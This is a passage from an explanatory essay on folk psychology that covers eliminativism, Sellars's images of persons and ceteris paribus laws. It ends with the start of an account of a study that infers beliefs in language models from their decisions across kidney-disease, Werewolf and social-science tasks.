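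Matsui uses football to explain how this differs from merely changing one's mind. A referee may watch a video and withdraw an offside call, or the authorities may rewrite the offside rule. Someone who learns that Marta does not want to take the ferry after all is like the referee withdrawing a call. But someone who stops inferring what people will try to get from what they want has changed a rule, and so, strictly, has changed what she means by "want".

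Quine would ask how anyone could tell the two apart when there is no rule book. Matsui's answer, which borrows from Paul Grice and Peter Strawson, is that a distinction can be real even if its boundary is vague. How people correct one another also provides some evidence. If a child who is longing for cake says he is afraid there will be cake, his mother tells him the word he wants is "hope". But nobody corrects the novelist's English when she says she had hoped for the prize and got no pleasure from winning it. By this standard, the link between fear and aversion is part of the meaning of "fear", while the link between hope and later pleasure is an empirical belief about hope. The standard doesn't settle every case, since people would probably disagree about whether the depressed woman's doctor was misusing "want" or describing an unusual patient.

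Giving up a law that is part of a word's meaning changes the concept, but the new concept can still be a concept of the same thing. Newton's and Einstein's concepts of length differ because they support different inferences, but Sellars counted both as concepts *of length* because their roles are similar enough. How similar they must be depends on the purpose at hand. If psychologists replaced the law about action, the result might be a different concept that was still recognisably a concept of wanting. Sellars therefore allows for gradual change, which is easy to miss in Churchland's contrast between keeping beliefs and discarding them.

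### Are the platitudes too thin to be refuted?

Hilary Putnam held in his early work that everyday psychology was not a theory open to correction. Later defenders mostly made the more modest claim that it commits us to very little. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit argued in 1990 that to believe in beliefs and desires is to believe that something in people fills certain roles, and that everyday behaviour already gives overwhelming evidence of this. Horgan and Woodward likewise denied that a belief must be a separable part of the brain. If neuroscientists find nothing in the brain that resembles a sentence, or no separate part that corresponds to the belief that it is raining, they have refuted only what some philosophers added to the commonplaces of everyday psychology.

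This is a good defence against much of what Churchland says, but it doesn't make folk psychology irrefutable. If surgeons discovered that human skulls contained only radio receivers, through which someone elsewhere controlled every movement, nothing in people would fill the roles. No one expects such a discovery, but we can describe it, so even the thin claim is empirical.

The defence also has a drawback. Morton's core theory leaves open how people reason, so hardly any finding about the brain would threaten it, but Paul could not use it to predict that Marta will take the ten o'clock ferry. He needs richer principles for that, and those might be false. A defender who cites successful predictions as evidence for folk psychology can't then defend only the core theory whenever someone criticises the principles that produced them. She can fairly say that there would still be beliefs even if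 the richer principles were wrong in many details, but she then concedes that much of folk psychology could be refuted.

Thin platitudes also make it harder to say which states are beliefs. The retinal image raised the same problem in the toy theory. Even a thermostat has a state that varies with the room's temperature and a setting that it moves the room towards.

### Is "near-analytic" a stable position?

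Lewis considered what would follow if people treated the platitude "whoever believes she is in pain is in pain" as exceptionless. Suppose that one day the state that usually counts as the belief occurs in a woman without the state that usually counts as the pain. On Lewis's account, mental terms either all refer or all fail to refer, so she would not be wrong about her pain, but only because she would no longer have any mental states. Lewis neither accepted nor rejected the assumption that the platitude is exceptionless. Most people would rather allow that she had made a mistake, which is a reason to let the platitudes support one another without treating any of them as exceptionless.

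On that view each law is empirical, and only the claim that most of them hold if there are any mental states is true by meaning. This position is consistent and explains why people resist single counterexamples without being dogmatic, but it runs into trouble when refutations accumulate. Psychologists might refute the platitudes one at a time over a century, with people dropping each one as it is refuted. If the list shrinks with every refutation, most of the current list may be true at every stage, and nobody ever has to conclude that there are no beliefs, even when none of the original platitudes remain. If the list stays as it was at the start, people will at some point have to conclude that there never were any beliefs, although the refutation that forces this conclusion is no more dramatic than the others.

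Lewis admitted that a near fit is hard to analyse, though he thought it easy to understand. The history of science gives little help in deciding how close the fit must be. "Atom" once meant something indivisible, and physicists kept the word after they had split atoms, but chemists gave up "phlogiston". A neuroscientist who had refuted half the platitudes might report either that there are no beliefs or that beliefs are not what people thought, and more brain research might not help her choose.

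## Whether exceptions empty the laws

Churchland hedged his law about inference with "barring confusion, distraction, etc.", and he hedged his law about action in a similar way. Every plausible law of folk psychology needs a hedge like this. But if we can use the hedge to explain away any failure, nothing could count against the law, and we would learn nothing from it about how people think or act.

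### False or trivial

In 1991 the philosopher Stephen Schiffer discussed the simple law that if a person wants something, she'll take steps to get it. As it stands, this is false. A man on a diet may want a second slice of cake but leave it because he would rather lose weight. We could add "unless she has a stronger desire that conflicts with it", but she might also faint, fall asleep or forget, and the list of exceptions has no obvious end. If we cover them all with "unless something interferes", the law may no longer rule out any case in which she wants something but takes no steps to get it.

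The philosopher Marc Lange stated this dilemma in 1993. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011), he compared an empty hedge to the excuses of a runner who boasts that she can run a four-minute mile. Each time she fails, she mentions another exception, such as this track or sunny Tuesdays in March, until it is clear that her boast didn't commit her to anything.

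Some hedges can be replaced with a stated condition. A heated copper bar may fail to lengthen if someone is hammering on both ends, so "copper expands when heated" has exceptions. But a physicist can replace "other things being equal" with "if no outside force is squeezing the bar". In *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, Earman and Roberts (1999) call the use of the phrase in such cases lazy. They also argue that fundamental physics aims at strict laws, which need no hedge. Newton's second law relates a planet's acceleration to the total force on it, whatever forces there are. An astronomer who considers only gravity is assuming that no other force matters for that planet, and if she is wrong, the law is still true.

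### How large is the error?

Churchland gave the gas law a hedge too, against "very high pressure or density". For one mole of gas (about 6 × 10²³ molecules), the simple law is

*pV* = *RT*

where *T* is the absolute temperature and *R* is a constant. The Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals corrected it in 1873:

*p* = *RT*/(*V* − *b*) − *a*/*V*²

Here *b* allows for the room the molecules take up, and *a* for their attraction to one another. Suppose we put a mole of carbon dioxide in a one-litre flask at 300 kelvin, which is a warm day. By the simple law it should exert 24.6 atmospheres. The molecules take up about 0.043 litres, which raises the figure to 25.7, but their attraction reduces it by 3.6. Van der Waals's equation therefore gives 22.1. The error depends on how tightly we pack the gas:

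| Volume of one mole | Simple law | Van der Waals | Simple law too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 litres | 2.46 atm | 2.44 atm | 1% |
| 1 litre | 24.6 atm | 22.1 atm | 11% |
| 0.5 litres | 49.2 atm | 39.5 atm | 25% |

Van der Waals's equation is also only an approximation, but it lets an engineer replace "very high" with a number. If she can accept an error of 1% from the simple law, she can work out roughly how much volume the gas needs. She also knows why the simple law fails, and she can measure the pressure to check.

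Nobody can do this for "distraction" in its ordinary sense. We can't say how loud a radio has to be before a listener stops drawing conclusions, or how many he will miss. But the word isn't just a label for whatever went wrong, because we can usually tell that a man with a toothache is distracted before we see whether he draws a particular conclusion.

Psychologists can also measure the effects of particular kinds of distraction. In 1974 Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch asked people to repeat strings of random digits while they judged simple statements about the order of two letters. The digits made them much slower but hardly less accurate. A physicist would want this kind of information about a hedge, and the result might surprise someone who assumed that distracted people fail to draw conclusions. But the experiment covers one kind of distraction and one kind of reasoning, so it doesn't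 tell us about grief or toothache. And no experiment could measure the effect of all the unlisted exceptions that "etc." covers.

### Completing the law at a lower level

In 1987 Jerry Fodor argued that psychology, like all the other special sciences (those outside fundamental physics), has hedged laws that are neither false nor uninformative. Geologists expect younger rock to lie above older rock, other things being equal, though folding can turn the layers over. In Fodor's view, a special science usually can't explain exceptions to its laws in its own vocabulary, but a lower-level science can. A psychologist might be unable to explain in psychological terms why a woman failed to act on her desire, while a neurologist could find that she was having a seizure.

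Fodor developed this proposal in 1991. A desire to see one's brother must consist in some physical state of the brain, which he called a realizer of the desire. A completer is a further condition that, together with the realizer, strictly guarantees the action, although neither guarantees it alone. On the simplest version, the hedged law is true if every realizer has a completer, even if nobody can list the completers.

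Schiffer objected that such conditions probably don't exist for every brain state that could realize a given desire. Many different states could realize it, and he saw no reason to expect that each has some further condition under which it would guarantee the same action. He concluded that psychology has no laws of this kind.

Fodor accepted the objection and weakened his requirement. A realizer could now lack a completer for one law about the desire if it had completers for many other laws about it. Peter Mott (1992) answered with the "law" that thirsty people eat salt. The brain states that realize thirst probably have no completers for this law, but they have completers for many others about thirst, such as the law that thirsty people look for water. So Fodor's weaker requirement would make the salt law true. Arnold Silverberg suggested also requiring that enough realizers of thirst have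 completers for the salt law itself. This blocks Mott's example, but, as Earman and Roberts acknowledge, "enough" is about as vague as "other things being equal".

But Schiffer may have asked for too much. When a hot stone touches a cold one, heat flows into the cold one. A few of the possible arrangements of molecules in the stones would send heat the other way, but physicists still accept the laws of thermodynamics because they can show that such arrangements are rare enough to ignore. A psychological law could likewise hold despite a few brain states that never led to the expected action, though nobody can yet say how rare those states are.

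### Explaining each exception

Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey (1995) asked for explanations of a law's exceptions rather than conditions that would guarantee the action. They compared a hedge to a cheque, because anyone who asserts a hedged law promises that every exception has an explanation independent of the law's failure. Roughly, whatever interfered must also explain something else. The law must also explain some things itself, and its terms must be fit to appear in laws.

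We can apply this to the law about action, using Paul's prediction that Marta would take the ten o'clock ferry to see her brother. Suppose Paul was right about all her beliefs, desires and abilities, but at half past ten she was still at her kitchen table.

In one version of the story, her bank rang at nine to tell her that someone had emptied her account. Since then she has let the milk boil over and put her keys in the fridge. The shock explains both of these as well as the missed ferry, and neither was a result of her missing it. The bank also has a record of the call. Paul therefore has evidence that she was distracted apart from the missed ferry itself, so he can use the distraction to explain the exception.

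In another version, nobody rang. Marta finished the crossword, talked sensibly to the postman and watched the clock pass ten. She says she still wants to see her brother, and she can't explain why she didn't go. If Paul insists she must have been distracted, his only evidence is that she missed the ferry, so he is making excuses for the law as the runner did for her boast.

Paul's failure doesn't show that the law is false. Pietroski and Rey require only that an independent explanation exist, whether or not anyone has found it, and a doctor might discover next week that Marta had a small stroke. But experience can still count against the law. If people often behaved like this and careful searches turned up no such explanation, we would have good reason to give the law up.

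Some absurd laws also pass the test. Earman and Roberts consider the claim that, other things being equal, spherical bodies conduct electricity. A rubber ball doesn't, but its molecular structure explains why, and also explains how it responds to heat. The same goes for every other sphere that fails to conduct. Gerhard Schurz later proved that a law can pass even if its two halves are unrelated, as long as whatever happens in each case has a cause that someone could identify independently. For example, the test would allow a law that, other things being equal, anyone who looks to the right will see a kangaroo.

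So the test is more useful for exposing bad excuses than for identifying good laws. It also has to rule out laws like the one about spheres, in which the first condition makes no difference to the second. Earman and Roberts doubted that anyone could define the right kind of relevance without already relying on the notion of a law.

### Doing without hedged laws

They concluded that hedged statements are not laws. On their view, a phrase like "other things being equal" usually marks work in progress. Scientists have found something that seems to hold in a vaguely defined range of cases, and they hope to find a similar but more precise generalization. Boyle's law, that pressure and volume vary inversely at a fixed temperature, doesn't need the phrase. It is false but a good enough approximation for some gases and conditions.

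They also argue that the special sciences can explain things without hedged laws. They discuss Jeffery Paige's study of political activity among farm workers between 1948 and 1970. Paige looked for a correlation between this activity and the workers' economic relations with people who did not farm, controlling for factors such as whether progressive urban parties were nearby. Such a result concerns a specific population and specific factors, and it can help explain a particular revolt without being a law.

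Lange thought they were too strict. In *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?* he pointed out that people understand open-ended hedges. His example was that only aristocrats became officers in the eighteenth-century British navy, unless a man was an aristocrat's protégé, or there was fraud, or he had shown unusual gallantry, "or something like that". Most readers can tell roughly what else would count as an exception. Lange argued that scientists acquire a similar shared understanding in training.

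His main example is a law about islands. The number of species *S* of a given group on an island of area *A* is

*S* = *cA*ᶻ

where *c* and *z* depend on the group and the islands. If *z* is 0.3, an island ten times as large has about twice as many species. The law fails for chickens if farmers pack them into sheds, but biologists who study islands don't count this against it, because they aren't trying to explain farming. Lange added that the law would still have held if birds had had organs that slightly weakened gravity, though this would break a law of physics. Biologists may therefore have explanations that physicists can't replace.

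Earman and Roberts were not satisfied with an appeal to shared understanding. Astrologers could say that only they know when the stars' influence fails. Even honest experts might gradually change what they count as interference to suit the results. This is a danger in everyday psychology, where the person who predicted that Marta would take the ferry usually also decides whether she was distracted.

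In *There is No Such Thing as a Ceteris Paribus Law* (2002), James Woodward also denied that there are hedged laws. He proposed that scientists look instead for relations that remain stable under intervention. An intervention changes one thing and affects the outcome only through that change. Moulding a rubber or copper ball into a cube doesn't affect whether it conducts electricity, so shape is irrelevant. But if we tell Marta that the hospital has stopped all visits, she will probably stay at home, so her belief makes a difference to what she does.

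This supplies the relevance that the sphere example lacked, and it often lets researchers test without listing everything that might interfere. They could tell a random half of 200 commuters that the ferry was running late and see how many more of them took the bus than in the other half. Some commuters would be tired or preoccupied, but random assignment would tend to spread them evenly between the two groups. Changing only that belief would be hard, since the news might also make people anxious or angry.

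Woodward argues that a generalization can be stable within one domain despite exceptions outside it. Economists, for example, want their principles of choice to hold when prices or information change, but they don't usually care that brain surgery could make people stop following those principles.

Lange objected that Woodward's account could not distinguish laws from accidents. A lift illustrates the problem. Pressing the button marked 3 takes the lift to the third floor, and this relation is stable under intervention and useful for prediction. But it depends on how someone happened to wire the building, and a child can know it without having any theory of lifts. Woodward can answer that stability comes in degrees. The same button might do something different in the next building, whereas the connection between people's desires, beliefs and actions holds for most strangers in most places.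 This seems right, but it doesn't show that our knowledge of the connection amounts to a theory.

One way to keep the laws without the hedges is to state them as tendencies, as John Stuart Mill did in 1836. He denied that a balloon is an exception to the law that heavy bodies fall, because the law is that they *tend* to fall, and the air prevents the balloon from doing so. Similarly, we could say that people tend to do what will get them what they want. But to predict anything, we also need to know how tendencies combine, and everyday psychology has no rule for combining desires like the one physicists use to add forces. Decision theory has such a rule, but people's judgements don't always fit its assumptions, as the Linda experiment showed.

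### Causes without strict psychological laws

Davidson believed there are no strict psychological laws, yet he held that reasons cause actions. This looks inconsistent because he also thought every cause and its effect must fall under a strict law.

Davidson's solution again depends on the difference between events and descriptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguished generalizations that scientists can make precise in their existing vocabulary from those that require a different one. The first kind requires a closed and comprehensive system, which he thought only physics provides. Psychology isn't closed, because physical events such as a falling branch can interrupt a train of thought. But if Marta's wish to see her brother caused her to walk to the pier, a strict law can cover the two events under physical descriptions, perhaps as a change in her brain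 and a movement of her legs. Her wish is therefore also a physical event. Davidson called this view anomalous monism, where "anomalous" means not governed by laws.

Many philosophers have objected that, on this view, the event's being a *wish* seems to make no difference, since the strict law mentions only its physical features. Woodward's approach offers a partial answer. On that approach, if changing what Marta wants would change what she does, her wanting it makes a difference, even if there is no strict law about wants.

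### Compared with biology and geology

If a theory had to have strict laws, folk psychology would not be a theory, but neither would most of biology and geology. So exceptions alone can't disqualify folk psychology. Lipton observes in *All Else Being Equal* that even in astronomy, planets are supposed to move in ellipses other things being equal, and none of them does.

Schurz has a good suggestion, which is that many of these hedges mean "normally." On this reading, "Birds can fly, other things being equal" implies that most birds can fly, so we could refute it by counting birds, whatever excuses we had for the ones that stayed on the ground. He argues that evolution makes such generalizations likely to hold, because creatures whose working parts usually failed would not have survived. The law about action makes sense on this reading too. If most thirsty people ignored water that they knew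 was within reach and had no reason to avoid, the law would be false, even if we called them all distracted.

The hedges don't empty the laws of folk psychology, but they are worse than those of biology or geology, where scientists can check for the exceptions. A geologist who finds old rock above young can look for upside-down ripple marks to check whether something turned the layers over. According to Mendel's law of segregation, each egg or sperm cell receives only one of a parent's two copies of a gene. Sometimes the chromosomes fail to separate and a cell receives both, but biologists can see this under a microscope, and they know that it happens more often in older mothers.

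Everyday psychology has some checks of this kind. We can find out whether someone slept badly, drank too much or had a shock, as Paul did in the first version of Marta's story. But we rarely know how often these things stop people from acting on their desires, and we often decide that they did only after a prediction has failed. Folk psychology therefore seems to be the same general kind of theory as those in the special sciences, but much rougher. This is enough to support Churchland's claim that its laws could be false, but it doesn't show that they are.

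## Persons and intentions if the theory were replaced

If scientists found that the laws of everyday psychology were badly wrong and had a better theory to replace them, Churchland would conclude that nobody ever had beliefs or desires. Although Sellars wrote in 1956 that for describing and explaining the world, "science is the measure of all things", he did not think science could do away with persons, and he explained why in his 1962 essay on the scientific image of man.

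### The manifest and scientific images

In that essay Sellars contrasts two conceptions of human beings and their world. The manifest image is the everyday conception after centuries of refinement. Its basic objects include persons, animals and material things such as rivers. People who use it can reason carefully, critically and even statistically, and they can discover by trying it that litmus paper turns red in acid. But Sellars stipulated that they don't explain such discoveries by positing things nobody can perceive. That method belongs to the scientific image, in which a human being is a complex physical system. Both images are idealisations, like a frictionless surface.

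Sellars thought the manifest image developed from an older one in which everything was a person. People who said that the wind had blown down a house meant that it had decided to, or had acted thoughtlessly, and that someone might have persuaded it not to. Later they thought the wind had only habits and impulses, and finally that it had neither. On this account, people formed the concept of a mere thing by taking away parts of the concept of a person.

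Garfield (2012), in *Sellarsian Synopsis*, points out that thoughts surely belong to the manifest image, yet Jones posited them to explain behaviour, a kind of reasoning that Sellars's definition of the image excludes. Part of the answer may be that Sellars let the manifest image include events people can introspect, so thoughts would have qualified once Dick had learned to report them. Jones's original reasoning still looks scientific, however, which suggests that the manifest and scientific images were never as separate as the definition implies.

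Sellars wrote that the manifest image and the scientific image each purport to be complete. Scientists test their theories by looking at ordinary things such as dials and litmus paper, but a finished theory is supposed to cover everything, including the dials and the scientists. Anyone who accepts it will regard the manifest image as a useful approximation. A defender of the manifest image replies that scientists can't reject it without rejecting the observations that support their theories. Sellars thought this reply confused how people reach a theory with what must be true if the theory is true. Astronomers, for example, began by recording where the sun rose and set, and later used such records to argue that the earth moves.

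Sellars sided with science about what there is, but he also wanted a "stereoscopic" view that combined the two images, as the brain combines the views from two eyes. He thought more was at stake with persons than with tables. Human beings, he wrote, are creatures who think of themselves as persons, and to the extent that this conception failed to survive, they would not survive either.

### Why thoughts cause no clash

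Sellars found it easier to fit thoughts into the scientific image than a pink ice cube. The cube looks pink all the way through, and every part of it, however small, looks pink. Colourless particles don't seem able to make up such a cube in the way that pieces of wood make up a ladder. Thoughts don't raise this problem because people conceive of them by their roles, as his comparison with chess was meant to show. When Marta notices that she is thinking it is cold outside, she is aware that something like saying "It is cold outside" is going on in her, but not of what it is made of. Sellars suggested that, in the same way, a doctor might posit germs, modelling them on rabbits because both multiply, and biologists could later identify the germs with bacilli.

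Descartes would have objected that we knew what thinking was before we knew anything about the brain, so thinking can't be a brain process. Sellars answered that we also knew what tables were before we knew anything about particles, and Descartes accepted that a table is really a system of particles.

This shows only that there is no barrier in principle. Neuroscientists still have to find brain processes with the right roles, and Churchland expects that they won't. He also distrusts definitions by role. Alchemists explained the properties of metals by spirits, one of which they called mercury. When chemists produced a better theory, a clever alchemist could have replied that having the spirit of mercury just means being shiny, melting when heated and so on, whatever a thing is made of. Alchemy, a terrible theory, would then have seemed safe from refutation by chemistry. Churchland's example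 is a good reason not to describe roles so loosely that something is bound to fill them, but it doesn't count against someone who would admit that there were no thoughts if nothing in the brain had the roles.

### What it is to call someone a person

Sellars believed that even if scientists accounted for thoughts and sensations, they would still have to deal with persons. Free will did not worry him much. He thought a scientist could answer the argument that a physical system obeying laws of nature can't make real choices. The scientist would do this by defining sufficiently complex concepts of character and choice. Predictable behavior need not express a person's character. For instance, a burnt child will predictably avoid the fire, but this doesn't express her character.

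Sellars's own reason was that calling someone a person does more than describe him. Suppose a sailor wanted to stay ashore but thought it was his duty to return to his ship, and the police made him spend the night in a cell instead. When we say this, we partly describe the sailor, but we also treat him as someone with whom we share rights and duties and, more basically, as a fellow member of a community. This community was once the tribe and is now almost all of humanity. Sellars allowed that it could include a dolphin or a Martian, because it extends to anyone with whom we can have a meaningful conversation.

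He identified the basic principles of a community with its most general shared intentions about how its members are to behave. They have the form

We shall do A in circumstances C.

The people of a riverside village might share the intention "We shall open the sluice when the river reaches the mark." A villager who thinks this is rehearsing an intention, which normally leads her to act. She isn't predicting that the villagers will open the sluice or explaining why they do.

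In *Ontology and the Completeness of Sellars's Two Images*, deVries (2012) distinguishes expressing an intention from ascribing one. A guest who has broken a vase can express an intention by saying "I will put this right." Her host can ascribe that intention to her by saying that she intends to put it right, which may explain why she has gone out to buy glue, but he can't express it for her.

A community intention is also more than an intention that every member happens to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an American who intends, as a citizen, that the winners of the last election take office, although she is personally horrified at the prospect. Sellars added that a person really shares a community's intention only if her own intentions reflect it where relevant. If this citizen joined a plot to keep the winners out of office, we would doubt that she shared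 the community's intention.

Two statements need reconciling only if both describe how things are and they seem to conflict. "We shall open the sluice" expresses an intention and doesn't describe how things are, so no scientific description can contradict it. Sellars concluded that the framework of persons has to be "joined" to the scientific image, not reconciled with it. We would describe the river, the sluice and our own bodies in the best scientific terms available, and state our intentions in those same terms. He admitted that for now we can do this only in imagination. His wording was not entirely consistent, because two pages earlier he had described the task as showing that the two could be "reconciled".

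If being a person depends on membership in a community, a tribe that shuts out strangers might seem correct to deny that they are persons. Sellars can reply that anyone the tribe could talk to already belongs to the widest community, whether or not the tribe admits it. Infants, and adults who will never be able to speak, are harder for him to include. He mentions "potential" membership, which may cover infants, but he doesn't say how far it extends.

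### The premise Sellars did not argue for

Sellars rejected a simpler way to fit persons into science, which is to define the concept of a person in scientific terms, as one might define a biochemical compound by its atoms. He considered this impossible in principle and called the impossibility "a strictly logical one". He said that he would not argue the point explicitly, but that his remarks about communities contained the essential clues.

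The argument seems to be as follows. Scientific statements, however complicated, say what is the case. "We shall open the sluice" expresses an intention instead, so no combination of scientific statements can mean the same thing. Thinking of people as persons involves thoughts that express intentions, so nobody can translate it completely into the language of science.

The argument is plausible, but it proves less than it may seem to. Nobody can translate "Hello" into physics either, yet greetings don't prevent a complete description of the world. A scientist can also report that the villagers share an intention to open the sluice. That report is a description, and nothing in the argument prevents her from restating it in terms of brains and behaviour.

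Sellars could accept much of this. Giladi writes in *Persons, Peirceish, perfidious pluralism* that Sellars distinguished logical irreducibility from causal reducibility. It may be impossible to translate talk of norms into descriptions, even though scientists can explain how creatures came to talk that way. DeVries quotes a related remark from another of Sellars's essays, that persons may "really be" bundles although the concept of a person is not the concept of a bundle. The unargued premise therefore protects a way of speaking and thinking without adding a special kind of object to the world.

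### Churchland's norms without beliefs

Churchland thought folk psychology was probably false because it explains too little, has stagnated and doesn't fit with neuroscience. He counted intentions among its posits, so replacing the theory would mean giving them up, along with beliefs and desires.

Some philosophers had objected that folk psychology sets a standard of rationality, and that people who fall short of a standard don't refute it. Churchland replied that the laws of folk psychology are not norms. The law that people draw simple conclusions from their beliefs relies on logic, as the gas law relies on arithmetic, and it looks like a norm only because we value the pattern it describes. Other laws of folk psychology describe patterns we don't value. One is that someone who wants a thing with all his heart, and learns that he can't have it, will be shattered unless he is unusually strong,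 though nobody thinks he ought to be shattered.

Churchland thought that norms would survive, but that people would restate them "at a more revealing level of understanding". A mature neuroscience would describe the ways a brain can work, and people would encourage the ones that were, say, more reliable or more efficient. A teacher who now praises a pupil for believing what the evidence supports might one day praise a pattern of brain activity that has no name in English. Churchland even imagined people giving up natural language for a system of "übersatzen", which would be neither true nor false and would not entail one another. These people would still have standards of good thinking, but would not apply them to beliefs.

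Standards do change with knowledge, as ideas about a good diet changed with the discovery of vitamins, but Churchland's account leaves a gap between describing the ways a brain can work and deciding which to encourage. Neuroscientists might discover which patterns were the most reliable, but they would still need to care about reliability. The thought "We shall encourage the reliable ones" is the kind of intention Sellars wanted to keep. Churchland could answer that caring is a brain state too, and that science will eventually describe it better. But besides describing that state, his imagined people would need to be in a state that moved them to act together, and it would function as a shared intention whatever they called it.

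### Can intentions stay if beliefs go?

Sellars faces his own difficulty because intentions have content. The villagers intend that the sluice be open when the river is high, so their intention is a propositional attitude, like a belief. If neuroscientists showed that nobody has states with this kind of content, there would be no intentions to join to the scientific image.

Intentions also depend on beliefs to produce action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the logic that Sellars devised for them, in which the word "shall" stands in front of the content of an intention. One principle is that an intention implies another if the content of the first implies the content of the second. Another, which he called "So-be-it", allows a person to add a fact to the content of an intention. With these the villagers can reason as follows:

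1. Shall [if the river reaches the mark, we open the sluice].
2. The river has reached the mark.
3. So, by So-be-it, shall [if the river reaches the mark, we open the sluice, and the river has reached the mark].
4. So, since the content of line 3 implies that we open the sluice, shall [we open the sluice].

They need line 2 to get from their general policy to opening the sluice, and we would ordinarily say that anyone who accepts line 2 believes the river has reached the mark.

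A defender of Sellars could point out that line 2 is about the river, not anyone's beliefs. The villagers can go through the whole argument without using the word "belief" or having any theory of what beliefs do. If Churchland has refuted only a theory that explains people's behaviour by their beliefs, the villagers can still state facts and form intentions as before.

This seems right for one villager thinking by herself, but people in a community have to ascribe beliefs and intentions to one another as well as express their own. If the watchman leaves the sluice shut and the fields flood, his neighbours need to judge whether he knew how high the river was and whether he had meant to open the sluice before they can blame or excuse him. Sellars's account also requires the members of a community to think of one another as sharing its intentions. So persons, as Sellars understood them, can't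 survive unless many such ascriptions, including ascriptions of belief, are at least roughly true.

Sellars would probably have agreed. According to deVries, eliminating mental states never really attracted him, and he was committed to the idea that scientists could construct successors to our present concepts of them. But in that case his defence of persons relies on his expectation that something in the brain plays the roles of thoughts. That expectation is empirical and could turn out to be false, and the difference between joining and reconciling does nothing to support it.

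### Whether science itself needs persons

DeVries thinks even the word "joined" is misleading, because it suggests that scientists could finish their image of the world and then add persons. Science is an activity as well as a body of theory. The theory of the atom doesn't mention persons, but the physicists who work on it judge whether an experiment was well designed and whether a colleague handled the data properly. They credit people for good ideas and blame them for misconduct. DeVries argues that a framework in which people can do science must already contain the language of individual and community intentions, so the two images have to share it.

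He also rejects the easy solution of saying that science can be the whole truth because statements about norms are neither true nor false. Sellars couldn't say this, since he explained truth itself in terms of norms. For him, a true statement is roughly one that the rules of the language would permit a speaker to assert.

Garfield uses a similar argument against Churchland. Scientists aim at knowledge, knowledge requires justified belief, and so nobody could have scientific grounds for denying that there are beliefs. Churchland replied to arguments of this type in his 1981 paper. Someone in the seventeenth century might have "refuted" those who denied that vital spirit exists by pointing out that a speaker without it would be dead, and his words meaningless. That argument assumes the theory it is meant to defend, just as Garfield assumes that knowledge has to consist of beliefs. Garfield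 also holds that scientists vindicate the manifest image when they explain how it is possible. But astronomers' explanation of why the sun seems to cross the sky doesn't show that it does.

Churchland can't easily dismiss deVries's argument, because it starts from norms, which Churchland wants to keep. If scientists need norms, they need to treat one another as answerable to those norms. The step from norms to intentions is weaker. For that step, deVries relies on Sellars's theory that norms are grounded in shared intentions. Churchland can reject that theory, but he would then need another account of what it is for a group to have a norm, and his paper doesn't give one.

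### The division among Sellars's heirs

Philosophers influenced by Sellars have tended to develop one half of his view and neglect the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Paul and Patricia Churchland, Ruth Millikan and Jay Rosenberg as "right-wing Sellarsians", who stress his scientific realism. The "left-wing Sellarsians", among them Richard Rorty, Robert Brandom and John McDowell, stress his claim that norms are social and irreducible.

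Churchland, a student of Sellars, adopted his comparison of mental concepts with theoretical ones and his view that science has authority over what exists. He did not adopt Sellars's proposal to join persons to the scientific image.

Millikan took up Sellars's less familiar idea of picturing. Sellars thought that simple statements about the world form a kind of map, as well as having meanings that depend on rules. People trained to say "red" when they see red things produce words in a pattern that matches one in their surroundings. In *The father, the son, and the daughter*, Millikan compares her use of this idea with Brandom's use of Sellars's claims about social practice. Her own account of correctness relies on natural selection. For example, a honeybee's dance that sends other bees to a bare field is incorrect because it fails to do what made such dances survive. Millikan tries to extend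 this kind of explanation to human thought and language, which would make shared intentions much less fundamental than Sellars took them to be.

The left-wing Sellarsians often start from Sellars's claim in the 1956 essay that to call a state knowledge is to place it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, and not to describe it empirically. Brandom built a theory of meaning on this idea, in which people give their words content by holding one another to standards as they give and ask for reasons. McDowell likewise holds that only a creature that can take part in giving reasons has concepts. Rorty drew on Sellars's shared intentions for his ethics, but he doesn't fit the label neatly. Churchland's 1981 paper cites a 1965 article by Rorty among the works that had helped to remove feelings as an obstacle to materialism.

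In *Prospects for a Stereoscopic Vision of our Thinking Nature*, O'Shea (2012) argues that each side rejects something it could accept. Brandom could allow that people who follow the rules of a language also produce a map of their surroundings. Millikan could allow that no account of evolution means the same as "We ought to open the sluice." An anthropologist might describe in purely factual terms what the villagers do when they say this, without saying it herself. Even Brandom grants that people need only be able to conform to regularities to take part in a practice with norms. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Sellars and His Legacy* reports that O'Shea nevertheless traces the division to a real tension in Sellars's own thought.

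Millikan's example also shows that a philosopher can stress science as much as Churchland does without giving up beliefs. She wants to explain how thoughts represent the world, and her explanation assumes that thoughts exist. The authority of science is not enough to justify eliminating beliefs and intentions. Churchland also needs his prediction that nothing in the brain will turn out to do what they are supposed to do.

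## Inferring beliefs in language models from what they do

Jones supposed that his neighbours had thoughts because this would explain what they did. Some researchers now reason similarly about large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. If a model recommends a kidney test for one patient and not another, an observer may say the model believes that only the first is likely to be ill. This explanation is worth little unless it also helps predict what else the model will do. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether such explanations do so for nine models of very different ability.

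### Sixteen questions about one patient

The tasks cover three subjects. For kidney disease, a model reads a short profile of a patient from an American health survey, such as a 70-year-old man of normal weight with no diabetes. For Werewolf, a party game in which most players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, it reads a transcript and judges one of the players. For social science, it reads the materials of an experiment and predicts which of two groups gave the higher average answer. In one experiment, some people read about rising share prices and others read about a mobile phone network, then both groups said how well blue-collar workers had been doing.

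There were 500 cases in each subject, and Smolin and Wilder asked every model sixteen questions about each case. Three questions asked how likely something was, for example that the patient had kidney disease. The model answered one with a number, one with a phrase such as "somewhat likely", and one by choosing from five ranges. The other thirteen asked for a decision. One of these set no terms, and the other twelve set them in three different ways. In the kidney cases, for instance, a prompt might tell the model to:

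- screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least one third;
- treat missing a sick patient as twice as costly as screening a healthy one; or
- say whether to accept a bet that wins 2 points if the patient is sick and loses 1 if not.

These are the same decision for anyone who cares only about average results. If *p* is the probability of disease, the bet's average payoff is 2*p* − (1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above one third. Other versions put the threshold at 20%, 10% or 5%.

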